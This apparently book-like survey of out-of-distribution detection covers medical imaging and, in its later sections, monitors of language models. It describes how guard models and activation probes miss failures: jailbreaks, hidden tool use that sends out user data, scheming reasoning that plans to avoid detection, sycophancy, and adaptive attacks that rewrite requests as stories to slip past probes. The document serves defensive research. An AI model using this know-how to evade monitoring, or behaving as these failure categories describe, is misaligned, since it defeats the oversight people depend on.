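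None of these guarantees covers how many OOD inputs an alarm detects. An alarm that scored inputs at random would satisfy them all but catch only 5% of OOD inputs. The fraction an alarm catches depends on the score and the shift. The guarantees also don't cover the classifier's errors, since flagging an ID input counts as a false alarm even if the classifier gets that input wrong.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that unnoticed outliers in the held-out data usually make an alarm miss more unusual inputs. Suppose 5 of the 99 held-out scans are corrupted and have the five highest scores. If the threshold is the 95th smallest score, it comes from a corrupted scan, so the alarm flags only inputs that look more unusual than that scan.

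### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common shifted inputs are. Suppose 1% of inputs are shifted, and a detector flags 90% of shifted inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 shifted ones and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

The same arithmetic applies to an alarm for failed segmentations. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) used stored scans to test six alarms for a network already in use at their hospital. Three readers judged by majority vote that 13 of 400 segmentations had failed. The best alarm measured how much five networks disagreed about the liver's surface. It caught all 13 failures but also flagged about 46 good segmentations, so only 22% of the segmentations it flagged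 had failed. It still reduced the number of scans to check from 400 to about 59.

None of the six alarms used a density estimate. Setting their thresholds required examples of failure, and a radiologist had to review 400 other scans to find 52 failures. Bennett and colleagues warn that updating the network may require repeating this work. A threshold set at a quantile of in-distribution scores doesn't require examples of failure, but it sets only the false alarm rate.

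A developer who tests many inputs together can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most α*k*/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms is at most α, averaged over possible held-out sets.

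The procedure can meet this limit by flagging nothing. With 99 held-out cases, no p-value can be below 0.01. At α = 10%, the procedure flags nothing among 1,000 inputs unless at least 100 of them have a p-value that low. If only 10 inputs are shifted, about 20 will have one, including ordinary inputs that do by chance, which is too few to flag any. The developer would need 9,999 held-out cases for the procedure to flag a lone, very unusual input.

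### Another reference set or another training run

Even with a fixed threshold, the verdict on an input can depend on which reference examples the developer happened to collect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by drawing 200 new reference sets from the original one, with replacement, and recording how much each input's score varied. Their score was the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for inputs too close to the centre of all the data. Apart from the penalty, the standard deviation of the score is approximately

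$$T(x)\approx\frac{\sigma_c(u)}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

Here *n_c* is the number of reference examples in the nearest class, and σ_c(*u*) is the spread of that class along *u*, the direction from its mean to the input. If the score is *s* and the threshold is *t*, the chance that a new reference set would move the score to the other side of the threshold is about Φ(−|*s* − *t*|/*T*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

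Small classes therefore have less stable verdicts. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, the reference counts ranged from 80 to 4,693. If two classes of those sizes have the same spread, *T* is 7.7 times as large for the smaller one. At a distance from the threshold where a verdict has a 0.6% chance of reversing in the larger class, it would have a 37% chance in the smaller one. Lee and Kang's full formula explained 92% of the variation in *T*, but only 28% when they replaced each class's count with the average.

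They also tested deferring the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis distances. The remaining verdicts were 3% to 13% less stable than after deferring inputs at random. Very distant inputs tended to lie in directions where the classes vary little, so their verdicts were the most stable, though not necessarily correct. Deferring them left the less stable verdicts behind. A large distance is therefore a poor sign of an uncertain verdict, but this doesn't count against using the distance to detect inputs outside the validation distribution. The study measured stability for the simpler score, and a Mahalanobis alarm may be less stable because it also requires estimating a covariance.

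Retraining the network can have a much larger effect on which images are flagged. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a small ResNet to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy noise added. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. The alarm used the distance to the nearest training example in feature space instead of a Gaussian density, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ID images. The table shows results for four of the copies on 1,345 simulated images without the noise and 1,345 real radar images.

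| Copy | Simulated: flagged | Simulated: classified correctly | Real: flagged | Real: classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 30.3% | 79.9% |
| C | 48.3% | 99.1% | 15.8% | 81.1% |
| D | 90.6% | 93.5% | 32.1% | 87.2% |

All four copies had nearly the same false alarm rate, flagging between 1.3% and 1.6% of new images with the training noise, but they flagged between 48% and 92% of the same simulated images without noise. A developer who retrains a network can't assume that an alarm with the same false alarm rate will detect the same shifts.

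Every copy also flagged more of the simulated images than of the real ones, although it classified the simulated images more accurately. The alarm was more informative within the real images. Copy A correctly classified 76% of the real images it accepted and 52% of those it flagged, and the other three copies were also more accurate on the real images they accepted.

### Rejecting sensor readings in eye surgery

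In *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023) built an alarm for a robot that holds a needle near the retina. A probe in the needle measures reflected light at different depths about 700 times a second, and a network estimates the distance to the retina from these measurements. A wrong estimate could cause the robot to injure the eye, so the alarm has to reject unusable measurements before the robot acts on them.

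The alarm treats ten consecutive signals as one image and passes it through a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. For each of nine blocks of layers, it averages the features over the image and measures the Mahalanobis distance from a Gaussian fitted to that block's averages on 334 hand-picked good readings. The score is the sum of the nine unsquared distances, and the alarm rejects the reading if the score exceeds a single threshold.

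The recordings came from four pig eyes outside the body, with one eye reserved for testing. Jungo and colleagues corrupted part of the 2,000 test readings with noise, blur, stripes and other changes, then measured the distance error on the readings that each alarm accepted. With the Gaussian alarm, the error stayed almost constant even when 90% of readings were corrupted. A Gaussian fitted to the raw signals, the likelihood from a Glow model and the distance network's own uncertainty all did worse than accepting every reading, because they rejected good readings and kept corrupted ones.

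This test didn't require choosing a threshold, since each alarm rejected exactly as many readings as were corrupted. That number would be unknown during surgery. At about 70 ten-signal readings a second, a 5% false alarm rate would reject three or four good readings each second. The robot could probably skip these if they were scattered, but a long run of rejections would leave it without a distance estimate.

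A second test used 258 readings with real corruptions and 258 good ones. The Gaussian alarm again ranked the readings best, beating a learned monitor trained on artificial corruptions. Nobody could mark the retina in the corrupted readings, so this test measured detection but not distance errors. Neither test took place during live surgery.

### From single inputs to a stream

An alarm for single inputs classifies each one separately, while a test on a stream detects whether the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose a clinic receives 100 scans a day and uses the alarm from the base-rate example. With 1% of scans shifted, it flags 5.9 scans a day on average. If the shifted share rises to 5%, it flags 9.3. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so one day's count is weak evidence of a change. But over ten days the expected total rises from 59 to 93, an increase of more than four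 standard deviations of the ten-day total. The clinic can be confident that something has changed, even though about half of the flagged scans are still ordinary.

To recognize a shift, the clinic needs to know its normal alarm rate. If it set the threshold with 99 held-out cases, the actual false alarm rate could easily be 8%, and a clinic expecting 5% would mistake the extra alarms for a shift. Combining conformal p-values has the same weakness because they all depend on the same held-out set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives a false alarm for 20.5% of large ordinary batches, instead of the intended 5%, when each batch is three times the size of the held-out set.

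Statistical process control, which comes from manufacturing, offers charts for tracking a daily average. The simplest chart raises an alarm when the average is more than three standard deviations from its normal value μ₀. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations:

$$S_i=\max\big(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-k\big)$$

CUSUM raises an alarm when the sum *S_i* exceeds a limit *h*, and a matching sum tracks decreases. Common settings are *k* = σ/2 and *h* = 4σ. If the daily average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about σ/2 a day and crosses the limit after about eight days. The three-sigma chart would take 44 days on average. But CUSUM with these settings gives more false alarms, about one every 168 days compared with one every 370 for the three-sigma chart.

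Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, applied both charts to medical images. For chest X-rays, they used features from a network trained to separate healthy from abnormal adult X-rays. For CT, they trained a network to separate axial slices from slices in other orientations, so its training data already included examples of the shift. They scored images by Mahalanobis distance and by cosine similarity to the average training image, and used cosine similarity for the charts because it usually did slightly better.

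They first applied three-sigma limits to single images, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data. If the scores were Gaussian, these limits would flag 0.3% of ordinary images. But the limits flagged about 1% of ordinary images in the test against other types of scan, 15% in the test against children's X-rays, and more than 10% of axial CT slices.

Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60-day streams of 100 images a day. In the CT stream, the share of non-axial slices rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% after day 30. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, while the three-sigma chart raised its first on day 34. In the X-ray stream, 2% to 4% of images became other types of scan, and CUSUM detected this on the first day. It also detected children's X-rays within a day, but it had raised false alarms before they arrived. These delays are for sudden, simulated changes,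 and real changes may be slower. A chart also can't show whether the cause is the patients, the scanner or the hospital.

### Evidence from hospitals

Tests on stored hospital data come closer to real shifts. Merkow (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, describes a monitor that uses features from large pretrained networks. On data from Massachusetts General Hospital during the Covid-19 pandemic, it detected shifts correlated with changes in performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) also used X-rays from the arrival of Covid-19 and found that detection depended heavily on the number of images. Tracking performance alone detected input changes poorly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) aims to flag only shifts that harm performance, but its test over time also replayed stored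 data, using a model trained on pre-2018 data and tested on later half-years.

Three studies monitored systems in live use, but none tracked feature densities. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic that together ran more than 10,000 times a week. The team charted run counts, failures and scan settings. Two algorithms dropped to zero runs a week, one because someone had renamed a scan series and the other after a change in the computer systems. A density alarm would have missed both problems because it would have had no images to score.

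Scan settings also revealed a real input shift at the clinic. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed on scans from new photon-counting CT scanners. Cook and colleagues traced the crashes to large images and thin slices, and stopped sending the algorithm scans with images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The median time to prepare a case had been 44 minutes without the algorithm's output, compared with 19 minutes with it.

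van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, monitored segmentation for radiotherapy at a Dutch hospital for six months. They measured how much clinicians changed each of 3,093 outlines before approving it. Where these measurements weren't normally distributed, they set the limits at percentiles instead of standard deviations. The charts flagged 93 outlines, 12 of which turned out to involve human errors. They also showed 16 lasting runs above or below the normal level. Four concerned the upper arm bone and followed a software upgrade, and clinicians had noticed the same drop in quality. A density fitted to the scans would have had nothing to detect, since the software had changed and the patients had not.

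Live charts can also mislead when they include few patients. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart that tracked the gap in accuracy between men and women for a model that predicts organ failure in intensive care. The chart briefly crossed its warning limit of 0.225, with a value of 0.231, then fell again, probably because some of the 18-day periods contained few patients. Such charts are still unusual in radiology. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) reports that monitoring there often depends on informal user feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

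## Density checks on monitors of language models

Developers of language models use learned monitors to flag requests and answers that could cause harm. Several studies from 2026 examine how these monitors fail on inputs unlike those in their tests, and whether a density score can detect what they miss.

### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Developers either train one on labelled conversations or give an existing language model written instructions. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier, often just a weighted sum, applied to activations that the monitored model already computes. It adds very little computation because it doesn't require running a second language model.

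For both kinds of monitor, the validated conditions include the topics, prompt lengths and dialogue formats in the test data, such as single questions, long exchanges or dialogues with software tools. A probe's validated conditions also include the version of the monitored model, because retraining that model changes its activations. A guard model takes only text as input, so developers can more easily reuse it with another model, although the new model's answers may differ from those in the guard model's test data.

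Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models, and retested the unchanged probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The information the probes used was usually still in the activations but had moved. In a targeted test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, without labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A density fitted to activations also depends on the model version, so developers should recheck it after fine-tuning.

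Prompt length can matter even more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). They set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes under several distribution shifts. The last row gives results for Gemini itself, instructed to act as a guard model.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
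|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard model | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. The long ordinary prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, and in a prompt that long, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average score. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this did not help much on long prompts. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack. Training on long prompts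 worked as well but cost 22 times as much. Multi-turn attacks remained difficult for every probe in the table, even though the training data included some.

A density alarm might have flagged the long prompts as unfamiliar, but a simple token count would have flagged them too. New kinds of harmful behaviour are harder to recognise with such a simple check.

### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

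In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether density scores help a guard model detect alignment failures unlike those in its training data. Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, so failures that are new to them are hard to find. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from a public dataset, and a language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the harm in each answer, and the score determined whether it was labelled safe or unsafe.

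The training set excluded seven kinds of failure, each of which became a test set:

- Jailbreaks are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, for example by encoding the text.
- In the missing-tools set, the assistant claims success after a software tool has failed, or pretends to have a tool that doesn't exist.
- In the hidden-tools set, the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone else.
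- In the insecure-code set, the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- In the scheming set, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- In the sycophancy set, the assistant flatters the user extravagantly instead of answering truthfully.
- In the controlling set, the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

The first four sets have prompts unlike those in training. The last three have familiar kinds of prompts, and only the assistant's final answer is unusual.

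Feng and colleagues added two density scores to the guard model. The first was the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian, fitted to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of safe training conversations. The second was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They trained a separate model on the safe conversations to predict each token from the ones before it, as PixelCNN does with colour values. For a conversation of *T* tokens,

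$$\log(\text{perplexity})=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

They then combined the scores:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

where *S*_OOD is either density score or the average of both after normalisation. They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of unsafe conversations of the kinds seen in training, so the tuning used no shifted examples. The threshold flagged 1% of 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

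| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
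| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven shifted sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper reports that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% (39% to 45% in the abstract), but these averages include the in-distribution unsafe set, where the guard model already does well. On the seven shifted sets alone, recall rose by a similar amount, from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the combined monitor still missed about three in five unforeseen failures.

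### Which failures the density scores caught

The two scores together helped most with jailbreaks, raising recall by 24 percentage points. They also helped with scheming, sycophancy and controlling answers, but barely helped with deception about tools or insecure code, where every combination caught less than 10% of failures.

Feng and colleagues attribute part of this to perplexity being an average over tokens. Flattery makes many tokens in an answer surprising, but a lie about a failed tool may change only a few, so the average hardly rises. The same happens with a small anomaly in a large image. Tool calls and code may also be more predictable than ordinary conversation, which would give them low perplexity, just as image models assigned high density to smooth pictures.

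In a plot of activations from a larger guard model, Qwen2.5-32B, in-distribution conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Adding the Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains on test sets far from this line, such as insecure code. But these relative gains are misleading, because recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

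Adding the scores also means that a confident "safe" score from the guard model can offset a large distance. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 4. A conversation with a guard score of 0 raises an alarm if its distance is above 80, but one with a guard score of −4 needs a distance above 160. This makes it harder to detect failures that the guard model confidently classifies as safe. Separate thresholds for the two scores would avoid the problem, but they would have to share the 1% false-alarm rate.

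Feng and colleagues trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their scores, but this did not help. Average recall on the shifted sets was 29.5%. The five models' outputs were highly correlated, unlike those of the segmentation networks, whose disagreement exposed many failures.

Larger guard models usually did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, average recall on all eight unsafe sets rose from 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% with 32 billion. With both density scores, the smallest model reached 36.7%, slightly more than the largest reached without them. In the Gemma 2 family, however, recall with both scores fell from 45.7% with 9 billion parameters to 40.8% with 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings didn't suit the largest model.

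More varied training data can help more than a density score. Training the Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the excluded failures and testing it on the seventh gave an average recall of 51.8%. Some of this gain came from similarities between the sets, because learning about one kind of tool deception helps with the other. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%. A developer can use this approach only for failures that someone has already thought of.

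### Modelling only safe use

A monitor can also be fitted without harmful examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted one to about 40,000 safe prompts. They passed each prompt through three text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. For each embedding, they computed four measures of how the prompt related to its neighbours, such as whether it fell close to a known safe prompt. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the resulting 12 numbers per prompt. The table gives results for some of the harmful test sets.

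| Harmful test set | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged when catching 95% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 15.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 53.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 67.0% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 81.4% |

The last column is what the paper calls FPR95, with harmful prompts as the positive class.

The OffensEval result is weaker evidence of harm detection than it appears, because the harmful texts are offensive social media posts while the safe texts are mostly instructions to an assistant. A detector could separate them by style or source without responding to the offensive content, just as an alarm for segmentation failures can detect which hospital an image came from instead of whether the segmentation failed.

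Ganguly and colleagues also tested an extreme case, a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers. They treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The two answers often differed only slightly, and even the preferred ones contained profanity. The AUROC was about 0.5. They concluded that the method depends on choosing the safe examples carefully.

Where harmful examples are available, a monitor trained on them usually does better than a density check. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on six language models. The Mahalanobis distance of the activations, fitted only to safe data, had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91, while a linear probe trained with unsafe examples had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The paper's own method, which groups the safe data into clusters and compares each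 input only on features that are often active, also scored below the probe, at 0.76 to 0.94.

### Harmless but unusual, harmful but ordinary

One can object that density is the wrong thing to measure, because many unusual requests are harmless and many harmful ones look ordinary. Feng and colleagues' results support this objection. They translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. The same combination flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code. The 1% false alarm rate applied only to conversations like those used to set the threshold.

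A density alarm can still be useful if developers don't treat it as a judgment that the conversation is harmful. Nobody has measured the guard model's accuracy on unfamiliar conversations, which is a reason to send them to a person or a more expensive monitor. If the reviewer finds a new kind of harmless conversation, the developer can add examples of it to the reference data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations reduced the share of Swahili conversations flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering average recall on the unsafe sets.

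A handful of examples can have a large effect because a Gaussian's variance depends on squared deviations. Suppose 40,000 reference conversations have variance 1 in some direction, and 20 Swahili ones lie 100 units from the mean. Including them raises the variance to about 1 + 20 × 100²/40,000 = 6. For another Swahili conversation equally far from the mean, the squared distance divided by the variance then falls from 10,000 to about 1,700.

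The wider Gaussian would also accept harmful Swahili conversations more readily, and the guard model would have to catch those on its own. The benchmark contains no such conversations. Before adding a new language or topic to the density's reference data, developers should therefore test the guard model on harmful examples in that language or on that topic. Otherwise the density alarm will stop flagging inputs on which the guard model hasn't been tested.

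### Alarms that exceed their intended rate

A monitor with a good AUROC may still work poorly at the threshold its operator needs. Gao (2026) examined this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* for activation probes on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. None of the probes was a density alarm, but the same difficulties arise with any score that needs a threshold.

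In one test, an agent received a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction. The probe used the agent's activations at the next step to predict whether the agent would obey. Gao set thresholds using 100 calibration cases in which the agent had made at least one safe attempt, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of such cases. On 75 test cases, the probe raised false alarms in 14 (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with the visible text raised them in 15 (20.0%).

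If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The test used different user tasks from the calibration, and the threshold did not generalize to them.

With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, neither monitor raised a false alarm, but the probe caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, and the combined monitor caught 1. Another version of the probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts but caught none of the 38 cases.

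Each case in this test consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. If each of *n* safe attempts independently has a false alarm rate *p*, the rate for the case is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 5% and ten attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A developer must therefore decide whether the limit on false alarms applies to each attempt or to the whole task, and calibrate the threshold accordingly.

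In a second test, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases. The strictest threshold these cases can set is their highest score. The chance that this threshold has a true false alarm rate of 10% or more is 0.9²³, or 8.9%, because all 23 cases would have to fall at or below the score above which the rate is 10%. Gao required this chance to be at most 5%, so 23 cases were too few.

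The same calculation gives an upper bound on the true rate. With *m* cases and no false alarms among them, the 95% bound is

$$1-0.05^{1/m}$$

For *m* = 23 this bound is 12.2%, so 23 cases without a false alarm can't certify a 10% rate. A developer needs 29 such cases to certify 10%, and 59 to certify 5%. The conformal rule needs only 9 cases for a 10% rate because it controls only the average rate over many calibration sets. Gao's procedure set no threshold in the browser test, so the monitor raised no alarms, and its false alarm rate of zero would look like success if reported alone.

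### Inputs chosen to look ordinary

All these uses of density assume that nobody has chosen the inputs to look ordinary to the density model. The assumption is reasonable when the inputs come from a new scanner, but less so when they come from a person trying to get past a monitor. Calibration doesn't protect against such a person, because future inputs then depend on the alarm. Gao states that the study's guarantees don't cover adversaries.

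Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must depart from typical language to succeed. As evidence, they report that their detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HILL, which rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a learner. But HILL's prompts were designed to resemble ordinary questions, not to score as typical under this detector. Feng and colleagues' benchmark also used a fixed collection of jailbreaks.

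An attacker who can see whether a request succeeds can keep rewording it. Even if an alarm caught 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, at least one of 20 would get through 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure would probably need fewer attempts. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and the Gemini 2.5 Flash guard model missed 21%.
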